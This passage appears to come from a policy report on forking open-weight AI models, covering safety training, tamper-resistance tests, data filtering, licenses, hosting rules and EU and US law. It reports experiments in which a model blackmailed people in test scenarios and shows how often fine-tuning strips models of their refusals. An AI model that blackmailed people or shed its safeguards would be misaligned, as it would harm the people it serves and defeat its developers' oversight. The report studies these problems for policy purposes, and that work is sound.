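The most efficient training used conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a difficult choice and Claude gave careful advice. This achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved behavior on a broader test much more than training on look-alike dilemmas had. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

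Kutasov and colleagues also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about those values and on stories of AIs behaving well. In related experiments, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic controlled that training, and the improvements may not survive fine-tuning by someone else.

By the end of the year, Anthropic's researchers still considered the problem unsolved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has these difficulties despite having far more data and expertise than almost any community that might fork a model.

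A community therefore has to choose how deeply to teach a model its values. A model trained only on sample conversations may speak respectfully at a funeral but return to its old manners in a quarrel over the inheritance. Explaining the reasons behind the manners should help them carry over to new situations, but it could also affect behavior nobody meant to change. A model that has learned why the young should obey their elders might be more willing to obey an elder who asks for something dangerous. Kutasov and colleagues taught values meant to support safety, so their experiments don't show how often teaching values that leave safety out would weaken it.

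Renaming a model might also weaken its safeguards. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, apparently because the model then acted less like the character Anthropic had trained. Communities usually rename the models they fork, so forks could have the same problem if other developers' safety training is also tied to a name.

### Defenses built in before release

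A community would have less to worry about if the original model's safeguards could survive retraining. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its refusals remain in place after later fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such defenses with a common set of tests, because earlier results came from different tests and were hard to compare.

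The main test covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defenses. The researchers altered each model in nine ways, ranging from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate removal of safeguards, then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a severely degraded model would be of little use to a criminal.

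All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where those with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

One defense against the loss of safeguards would have helped a careful community somewhat, but it would not have stopped a determined attacker. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 for the defended model and 0.35 for the same model without the defense. After deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards, both averaged 0.85. Accidental loss and deliberate removal therefore need separate treatment.

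Another defense lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before anyone altered the defended model, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Few communities would choose to fork such a model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of alterations. Some did better against a deliberately weak attempt. One defense, which the researchers had tuned for this purpose, cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper resistance might therefore stop careless or half-hearted changes even though it fails against a serious effort.

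Repairing refusals has the same limit. Han and Takahashi's correction works for a forker who wants the refusals back, but a user can remove it as easily as add it, and Han and Takahashi don't claim it withstands someone with access to the weights. They also warn that people could misuse the research behind it to weaken refusals, and they plan to release the corrections in stages.

Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that a model never learns it, rather than relying on safety training to teach the model to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering in a 2025 project named Deep Ignorance. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering appears to prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge afterward and can be reversed by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. TamperBench doesn't settle the matter,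 because it tested only defenses that rely on refusal.

If developers filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, a forker would have to find that knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model. That should be much harder than removing a refusal. But a user who already has a dangerous document can still ask the filtered model to explain it, and developers may miss some dangerous passages because the data for a leading model is too large for anyone to check completely.

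Filtering seems to work better against complicated harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It also works poorly where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking despite filtering, and removing much more would risk making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Anthropic has studied a possible way around this conflict. The method confines knowledge that has both good and bad uses to separate parts of a model, which can be switched on or off. A company could offer those parts only to customers it trusts. But it would have to leave them out of an open-weight release, because anyone who downloaded them could switch them on.

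Filtering fits the proposal that every fork keep a short list of safeguards, at least for biological weapons. A model can speak Quechua or discuss baptism without detailed knowledge of how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so a community could retune a filtered model freely with little risk to that protection. But fraud and harassment require little more than the ability to write convincingly, which every community wants, so a fork's protection against them still depends on refusals. The fork's maker decides whether to test and repair those refusals.

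## What licenses have done to forks

A developer that cannot stop people from removing a model's safeguards can still forbid it, usually through a license. A license lets others copy and change the owner's program or model on certain conditions. Sudden license changes have caused some of the best-known recent software forks. People who fork AI models often drop the original's license terms, and courts may not enforce all of those terms.

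### What each kind of license lets a forker do

The permissive MIT license lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" a program. Anyone who passes the program on must include the license text and the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, another permissive license common among AI models, also grants rights under the contributors' patents and requires forkers to mark the files they changed. Someone who forks a model under either license may keep the result private, sell it or publish it on stricter terms. Neither license limits what the fork does, so a fork that removes safeguards can comply as fully as one that adds support for Quechua.

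The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license, allows the same changes. But anyone who distributes a modified program must release it under the GPL and provide its source code, which prevents a company from turning a shared program into a closed one. Forkers also can't add restrictions, such as a ban on weapons work. Anyone could fork a model under the GPL again, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Few models have a copyleft license. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, counted 605,367 models with a stated license on Hugging Face, of which 0.6 percent had copyleft licenses, 62.8 percent had permissive licenses, and 19 percent had licenses written specifically for AI.

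Many of the AI-specific licenses are behavioral-use licenses. Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea in 2022 under the name Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The OpenRAIL versions let people modify and sell a model but forbid a list of harmful uses, and forkers must pass these restrictions on. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered Gemma models before version 4, similarly required anyone who published a fork to include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the fork's own terms and to give each recipient a copy of the agreement.

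Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people modify and distribute the model and own their changes. They must include the agreement with any fork, credit Llama and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their license, and they must delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps these conditions.

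The licenses forbid both serious harms and lesser ones. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews and impersonation. It also denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A company in Dublin therefore couldn't lawfully retune Llama 4 to speak better Irish. Google's restrictions on Gemma covered sexual chatbots, so they ruled out a fork for adult fiction even if it kept every refusal that protects other people.

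### Three license changes that caused software forks

A program's owner can set new license terms for future versions, but people keep the permission they already have for older ones. If they dislike the new terms, they can fork the last version released under the old license. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examines three such forks, of Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies use on their own data; Terraform, which sets up servers and other computing infrastructure; and Redis, a fast database.

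The companies that owned these programs complained that others, especially cloud providers such as Amazon, profited from them without contributing enough work. The owners adopted licenses that restricted competing services, so the programs no longer counted as open source. Companies have done this to about 18 projects since 2018. Foster found only five lasting forks, all of which followed license changes by three companies.

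| Original and fork | Regular contributors to the original, year before the change | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (changed 2021) and OpenSearch | 67 from Elastic, 3 others | 7 from Amazon, 2 others in the first year |
| Terraform (changed 2023) and OpenTofu | 21 from HashiCorp, 2 others | 31 people at 11 organizations in the first year |
| Redis (changed 2024) and Valkey | 6 from Redis, 12 others | 29 people at 10 companies in the first six months |

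Regular contributors made at least ten changes to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to the other programs.

The new licenses hardly affected who worked on Elasticsearch and Terraform, because the owners' employees wrote nearly all the code both before and after the change. At Redis, however, 12 regular outside contributors had made 54 percent of all changes in the year before the new license, and no outsider made as many as five changes in the six months after it. Most of Valkey's early contributors had previously worked on Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) reports that Valkey had 52 regular contributors at 13 companies by the end of its first year.

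OpenTofu's developers had much less experience with the program they forked. They came from companies that used Terraform, and none of them had contributed to it. Their success is encouraging for communities that fork AI models, because those communities rarely include anyone who trained the original.

OpenTofu and Valkey both began under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts projects shared by many companies, whereas OpenSearch belonged to Amazon until September 2024. Foster found that the two foundation projects drew contributors from a wider range of organizations. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the count for OpenSearch left out people who made between five and nine changes. Employees of one company, Spacelift, also wrote 55 percent of the new lines in OpenTofu's first year, compared with the 63 percent that Amazon's regular contributors wrote in OpenSearch's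 last year under Amazon. A neutral foundation also protects users because no single company can change the license on its own.

Two of the three original companies later returned to open source. Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025 added the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network, as a license option. Elastic wrote that it had changed its license in 2021 knowing that a fork would follow, and that "it worked", because Amazon was now committed to a separate product with a different name. Trollope (2025), writing for Redis in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, likewise says that its license change achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork, but admits that the change hurt the company's relationship with its community.

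Both companies had an interest in describing a costly decision as a success. Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that such license changes improve a company's financial results. Still, the two accounts are a problem for Fogel's argument that the threat of a fork restrains a project's leaders, because it can't restrain leaders who want their biggest competitor to leave.

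Terraform has kept its restrictive license, though HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) makes each version open source four years after publication. IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 and did not change the terms. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* calls the restriction narrow because it affects only companies that offer Terraform to others in competition with IBM's paid products. Spacelift is the main contributor to the rival project, so it has little reason to understate the restriction.

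If an upstream developer tightened its license, communities that fork its AI models would be in a weaker position than the programmers who left Redis, who could go on improving its code themselves. The communities could keep the old weights on the old terms, but few could afford to train a successor. To get a more capable model, most would have to accept the new terms or retune another developer's model.

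### Why developers are dropping use restrictions

Recent license changes for open-weight models have mostly loosened restrictions. Google replaced its own terms with Apache 2.0 for its newest open models, and its *Gemma 4* (2026) praises the license as a well-understood basis for modifying and reusing them. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta also used Apache 2.0 when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. DeepSeek had already chosen the MIT license for R1 in 2025, and Alibaba and OpenAI had chosen Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

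Competition seems to be one reason. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Meta hoped to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the model, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticized American restrictions for benefiting foreign labs. If two models are about equally good, a business has a reason to build on the one with fewer conditions. A lab that restricts how its model is used may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, and the model they switch to may have no better safeguards.

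Meta had already relaxed its rule against using a Llama model's answers to improve other language models. The Llama 2 license, in the copy kept by AboutCode, banned this, but the Llama 3.2 license allows it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The change helps forkers such as the makers of SEA-LION, who used AI to write much of their training material. But new licenses don't change the terms of older models, so forks of Gemma 3 and Llama 4 still come with use restrictions.

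### How licenses change from a model to its forks

Forkers also loosen terms themselves. Laufer and colleagues compared the license labels of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from. The labels differed in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (14.98 percent). They then arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best matched the direction of these changes. The Gemma license came first, followed closely by several Llama and OpenRAIL licenses. About 84 percent of the changes were to a license later in the order.

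Laufer and colleagues conclude that licenses drift from restrictive terms toward permissive and copyleft ones. But the 84 percent figure is the share of changes that follow an order based on the direction of changes, not on how strict each license is, so it is not the share that loosened the terms. MIT comes before both the GPL and a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use, so a forker who switches from MIT to either of these follows the order while adding conditions.

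Forks of Gemma that dropped its license most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of a lawsuit. Some forkers may not have considered the license, since fine-tuning programs automatically generate many of the model descriptions on Hugging Face.

The overall rate of 15 percent is also weak evidence of how often forkers keep a demanding license, because most models have permissive licenses, which are easy to keep. The share that changed licenses could be much higher among forks of models with use restrictions.

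### When a different license is a breach

Jewitt and colleagues also traced licenses from models to the applications that use them. They searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular models from Hugging Face, then compared each program's licenses with the model's. They judged that 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a program (35.5 percent) violated the model's license. In 85 percent of these cases, the model had an AI-specific license and the program had a permissive one. Of the programs that used a model with an AI-specific license, only 0.4 percent had an AI-specific license themselves.

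Many of these cases may be lawful. Suppose a programmer writes a note-taking app and publishes the code under the MIT license. One line of the code names a Llama model, which each user's computer downloads from Hugging Face. The programmer owns the code and can license it as she likes. Meta requires people to include its agreement when they distribute Llama or a product that contains it, but her code arguably doesn't contain the model. Users who download the model still have to follow Meta's terms, though they might not learn this from the app.

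Even if she included the model in her app, she could keep the MIT license for her own code and add Meta's agreement for the model. Jewitt and colleagues accept this in their description of AI-specific licenses. Their tool found a compatible license for 86.4 percent of the programs it flagged, so developers could fix most of the conflicts it identified without replacing the model.

The result also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licenses conflict. Only 1.1 percent of the same links were violations under the rules of an earlier study, and 3.2 percent under the rules of a European Union tool. Jewitt and colleagues object that the EU rules overlook the restrictions in AI licenses, so the low figures aren't necessarily more accurate. But the same links can yield 1.1 or 35.5 percent, so neither number reliably measures how many developers break the law.

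A published fork is a clearer case than an app because it contains a changed version of the original model's weights. For example, retuning Gemma 3 and publishing the result with an MIT label and no mention of Google's restrictions breaks Google's terms. The license changes that Laufer and colleagues found between models and their forks are therefore better evidence of breaches than the higher figure for applications, though some of those changes are lawful too.

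Developers also neglect the simple conditions of permissive licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labeled with the permissive MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licenses. Only 3.2 percent included both the full license text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub that used such models. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face, 7 had both. The researchers think the sites' designs contribute to the difference between models and applications, because programmers on GitHub expect a separate license file, while Hugging Face shows the license as a label on the model's page.

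A forker can't preserve a notice that the original never had. The legal danger is probably small in such cases, since a company that labels its own model Apache 2.0 would look foolish suing someone for leaving out text it had also left out. But most developers on Hugging Face are used to just choosing a label, and this habit does more damage to use restrictions, which reach the next person only if each forker passes on the full terms.

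### Whether a court would enforce a model license

Courts have enforced software licenses. In the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a company copied files from a volunteer-written program for controlling model trains without giving the credit that the program's open-source license required. The lower court treated the credit requirement as a promise the company had broken, but in 2008 an appeals court treated it as a condition of the permission to copy. Someone who breaks such a condition has no permission, so the owner can sue for copyright infringement and ask the court to stop the copying. Jewitt and colleagues also mention that in 2024 a French appeals court ordered the telecom company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL.

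These rulings concerned code that people had written. Training produces a model's weights automatically, and Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright largely doesn't protect them. If they are right, copying weights without permission doesn't infringe copyright, and the reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* doesn't help the developer. The license might still be a binding contract, but Henderson and Lemley think federal copyright law could override some contract claims.

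A contract also binds only people who agree to it. Meta's agreement treats anyone who uses or distributes Llama as having accepted the terms. That is plausible for someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website, but much less so for someone who downloaded a fork of a fork with an MIT label and never saw Meta's name. In a contract case, Meta would normally have to prove its own loss to win much money, which is difficult if a fork with its safeguards removed mainly harmed other people.

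Henderson and Lemley noted that some developers had suspended users' accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, so these questions were still largely untested when they wrote. A developer might do better with a trademark claim, because trademark law protects the name "Llama" whether or not copyright protects the weights.

### What a use restriction can do about a stripped fork

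A model's weights work just as well without a license. Meta can end a forker's license and demand that the forker delete the model, but first it has to find the fork and identify the person behind the account, who may be in another country. By then, other people may have compressed the fork and published their own copies. Meta also can't check whether the forker has deleted the model.

If a license forbids fraud but not the removal of refusals, someone who publishes a fork with the refusals removed can reply that he has never defrauded anyone. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 addresses this by also forbidding people to deliberately remove the model's safety measures. Such a clause needs to define "safety measures" carefully, because if the term includes every refusal, a community that retrains a model to discuss a massacre breaks the license, as does someone who retrains it to help with weapons.

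Use restrictions are most likely to influence businesses, because businesses can be identified and have customers and money to lose. If a commercial website that offers help with hacking runs on a fork of Llama with its safeguards removed, Meta can threaten to sue without waiting for evidence that a customer committed a crime. The site's owner may switch models rather than test the license in court. A restriction can also deter a cautious company from building such a service.

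Apache 2.0 gives a developer no comparable grounds to object. Someone can remove the safeguards from Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer, keep the required notices and sell access to the result without breaking the license. Criminal law still applies to fraud and hacking, but it is usually enforced only after the harm has happened.

Even when a license contains the right restriction, enforcement depends on the company that wrote it. A person defrauded with a fork of Llama stripped of its safeguards generally can't sue under Meta's license, because they aren't a party to it. Meta can sue, but it would have to pay for a lawsuit it might lose and risk driving away the developers it released the model to attract.

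## How community norms, hosting platforms and law shape forks

A use restriction in a license has little effect unless the company that wrote it goes to court. Forkers may also face disapproval from other developers, the rules of hosting sites, and the law. Disapproval once kept most programmers from forking one another's projects, but it has faded. Hosting sites now have the most direct power over published forks, while the law mostly leaves alone people who make small changes to a model.

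### The old taboo on forking

Open-source licenses let anyone fork a program, yet programmers of the 1990s rarely did so. In *Homesteading the Noosphere*, Raymond (1998) tried to explain why by comparing their unwritten customs to the way settlers come to own land. The chapter *Promiscuous Theory, Puritan Practice* lists taboos against forking a project, distributing changes to it without its leaders' cooperation, and removing anyone's name from its credits. Anyone who did fork a project had to plead dire necessity, justify the decision in public and give the fork a new name.

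Raymond thought the taboo against forking worked because programmers gave their work away and earned a reputation in return. After a fork, earlier contributors had their names attached to two projects but could rarely work on both, so strangers could spoil work they were known for. Programmers also left other people's projects alone so they could object if someone forked theirs. Many programmers gave more practical reasons, such as duplicated work and divided communities. *Ownership Rights and Reputation Incentives*, another chapter, accepts these reasons but argues that they can't explain why even bystanders reacted so harshly. This account draws on Raymond's knowledge of the community rather than on a survey.

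By 2014 programmers described forking very differently. Of the 11 Nyman interviewed, 10 said it was always acceptable, and the other approved of it when the original developers weren't doing their job. They still disliked forks that grew out of personal quarrels, and they worried about confusing users. But the only duty they all mentioned was to credit the program's earlier contributors.

The 18 maintainers interviewed by Zhou and colleagues were similarly relaxed about forks. Some worried that forks would split communities, but they mostly described this as a hypothetical danger. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the stigma around forking is largely gone and give GitHub much of the credit, because it made copying a project the normal first step in contributing to it. The evidence for this change is thin, since both studies were small and compared their results with older writings instead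 of following the same people over time. Nyman's interviews, which began in 2012, also suggest that attitudes had softened by the time GitHub became dominant.

Raymond's explanation suggests that disapproval would do little to restrain people who fork models. Disapproval worked on programmers who wanted the respect of the people whose projects they might damage. Most people who fork a model have never worked with its developers, and those who remove its safeguards may gain admirers for it. The surviving duty to give credit doesn't restrain them either, because they can credit the original model in full and still remove its safeguards.

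### What a fork may call itself

Trademark law can also require a fork to take a new name, as Raymond's taboo did. The best-known case involved Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *The end of the Iceweasel Age* (Willis, 2016) explains that Mozilla wanted to approve changes to any program that carried its brand. Debian needed to make changes, such as adding security fixes to old versions that its users still had. Mozilla could have given Debian special permission, but Debian's rules forbid licenses that don't extend to everyone who receives its software.

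In 2006 Debian therefore renamed its copy of Firefox "Iceweasel". A Mozilla vice president told Internet News that Mozilla had to follow certain rules to enforce its trademark. Debian went back to the Firefox name in 2016, after Mozilla relaxed its policy and agreed that Debian's changes didn't harm the browser. Iceweasel was barely a fork, since most of its code was the same as Firefox's. But users could tell from the name that someone other than Mozilla was responsible for it.

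Meta's Llama license, by contrast, requires anyone who publishes a model made with Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, and Meta licenses the trademark solely for that purpose. The Llama 3 license required "Llama 3", which Meta shortened to "Llama" in version 3.1 (*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, 2024). The Llama 4 license keeps the shorter form.

This rule makes a fork's ancestry easy to see, which helps researchers, and helps users check whether a known fault in Llama might affect the fork. It is less useful for identifying who changed the model. Suppose a language institute publishes "Llama-Quechua" and a stranger publishes "Llama-Helper" with the safeguards removed. Both names begin with Meta's brand, so a user could easily mistake either for a Meta product. If Llama-Helper produces instructions for poisoning someone, Meta may get the blame. Raymond thought the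 old taboo prevented this kind of damage to a reputation.

Meta's use policy also forbids removing the safeguards, so a person who ignores that rule may ignore the naming rule as well. Apache 2.0, which covers newer models such as Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, is closer to Mozilla's approach. It gives no right to use the original developer's trademarks except to describe where the work came from. A fork could then carry its maker's name and mention the original in its description, so users would know who made the fork and which model it came from.

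### What the hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face had almost no rules about models when it faced its first big controversy in June 2022. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on more than 130 million posts from a section of the message board 4chan known for far-right hate. Kilcher let the new model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 times in that section, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. One visitor prompted it with harmless tweets and got back a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews.

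Well-known researchers condemned the experiment. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors use it without technical skill. The company's staff later decided to block all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale note that people could use such a tool for research on hate speech detection as well as for harassment.

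GPT-4chan is a difficult case for defenders of value-retuned forks. It reproduced a real community's language and politics, and its maker removed no safety training because the base model, GPT-J, had none. But most of the people it insulted were outside that community, so a fork can reflect a group's values faithfully and still harm others.

Hugging Face then wrote proper rules, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value, especially in how models represent real people. Gorwa and Veale reproduce the August 2023 list of restricted content, which bans sexual material involving minors, hate speech, malicious code, and content that promotes "high-risk activities" such as weapons development. The list doesn't mention models with their safeguards removed. A fork that answers every question does not obviously promote weapons development, though a page advertising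 it for that purpose would.

The list also bans content that violates an applicable license. Hugging Face could therefore remove a Llama fork whose maker had violated Meta's terms by stripping the safeguards, without waiting for a court ruling. It could not use this rule against a similar fork of a model licensed under Apache 2.0, so the move to permissive licenses weakens the hosting site's rules as well as the developers' own.

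ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a later version of the policy, dated April 2025. This version lets Hugging Face remove content, close accounts and act case by case against content outside its listed categories. It also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to mandating safeguards, but ConductAtlas labels it as a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply to anyone else.

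GitHub's rule for AI tools bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To judge a project's purpose, GitHub's staff look at how it is set up, what its documentation recommends and which sites it links to. They can therefore distinguish a research tool from the same code advertised for abuse. But the rule doesn't cover help with fraud or poisons, and doesn't mention the removal of safeguards.

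Ollama, a service for downloading models and running them on one's own computer, has the vaguest terms of the three. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require lawful use, forbid users to "transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content" and let the company close an account for any reason, but do not mention modified models. Yet Ollama may matter more than Hugging Face to people who build on stripped forks. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 43 percent of the applications that use such forks mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

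All three companies could use their general powers against many stripped forks, but such forks remain easy to find. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU.

### What happened when sites removed models

The best evidence about removing models from a platform on a large scale comes from image generators. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned those designed to recreate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them, after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had organized to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The users gave the uploads bland names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up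 what each one did.

People who wanted the models could therefore still get many of them. But the copies found on Hugging Face numbered only about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted, and visitors could no longer find them there by searching for a celebrity's name. More copies may have existed elsewhere. The removal seems to have made the models harder to find, which would deter curious visitors more than determined ones.

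Hugging Face was slow to deal with the deepfake porn models newly arrived on its site. After Transformer sent it a list of them for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some and left others online. A year later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular image applications running on the site and found that 73 percent of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83 percent were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. Hugging Face's rules had forbidden sexual content without consent since at least 2023, so a similar rule against language models stripped of their safeguards might not change much unless the company also paid people to enforce it.

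Payment companies succeeded in pressuring Civitai because it needed their services. They have less power over someone who gives away compressed models for free, though they could still pressure the site that hosts the models.

### Whether to act against the largest redistributors

Three accounts published about half of the compressed copies of stripped forks. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply, where a hosting site's action would reach the most copies. Most users need a compressed copy to run a large model at home, so removing these copies would inconvenience them even if the originals stayed online.

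The case is weaker than the figures first suggest, because other people can easily replace a redistributor. The largest account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions so far. If it closed, those users could ask someone else. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR, in the report carried by WYSU, that he is already preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites start deleting stripped forks. One large account has disappeared, which might have provided a test, but 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it or measure how many of its models people can still download.

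Closing accounts would also hurt people with no interest in stripped forks. One of the three redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, of which at most 6 percent are stripped forks. Someone with an old laptop may depend on that account for a compressed model in their own language. A site could avoid this by deleting individual models instead, but it would have to identify the right ones. A search for the word "uncensored" would flag R1 1776, which produces answers on subjects the Chinese government censors, and miss a dangerous fork without that word in its name.

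That mistake would be political, and Hugging Face's record gives some reason to worry. It removed several models that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder said the terms of the underlying software forbade political uses and the site's own rules forbade impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden were still available. Gorwa and Veale add that Hugging Face published one of the removal requests with parts blacked out and none for another model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a government, a software owner or an ordinary user had complained.

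These were voice models, and two or three removals don't prove a consistent bias. Still, a company that hosts most of the world's open models can remove a community's fork with one decision. Under a fairer rule, the company would test whether a reported model helps with any of a short list of serious crimes, ignore its answers about politics, and publish the reasons for each removal. Hugging Face's current policy already lets users challenge a decision with the company or before an outside dispute body. The company would have to pay for the tests, and novelists or security researchers who use a model that fails them would have to find it elsewhere.

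### What European law requires of people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and releases it in the EU. The Act doesn't say how much someone must change a model to become the provider of a new one. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

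A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a language institute wants to retune a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The institute has 10,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. Its fine-tuning takes about

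6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

That is a millionth of the computing used to train the original model. The institute would need to use more than 300,000 times as much before it became a provider. If it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines would be fixed at about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still some 46,000 times what it used.

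Even national projects stay far below the Commission's threshold. The Qwen-based version of SEA-LION added about 0.3 percent to the amount of text used to train the original model, and so roughly 0.3 percent to the computing. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications, if any, would meet the threshold at first.

The threshold spares small communities duties they could hardly meet, but it also exempts forks stripped of their safeguards, because removing safeguards takes very little computing. It is based on the size of a change, even though the danger depends on what the change does. Most forkers who crossed it would still not have to preserve refusals. A provider's ordinary duties are to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, and for a modified model they cover only the modification. Only providers of the most powerful models, which the Act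 says pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give large developers a reason to consider what others might do with their weights before publishing them. They have little effect on a hobbyist's fork, because the hobbyist usually isn't a provider and an order to withdraw the original can't delete copies people already have.

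Hosting sites have lighter duties than large social networks under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face probably had fewer. Smaller sites must still apply their own terms fairly, which could help a community whose fork a site removes without good reason.

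### American rules that reach derivatives

No American federal law requires someone who modifies an open-weight model to keep its refusals. Existing federal law deals mainly with what people do with such models. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't apply to the model that made the images. WYSU reports that members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models with their refusals removed in April 2026, and that one member called it frightening.

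In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fork unless the forker had used a very large amount of their own computing power. This would have put the duty on a company with the money to meet it, but critics feared that no company would publish weights if it had to answer for changes made by strangers.

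SB 53, which California passed instead in 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must publish certain safety information and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The total includes fine-tuning, but only counts computing that the developer itself does. The language institute in the example above would use less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold amount.

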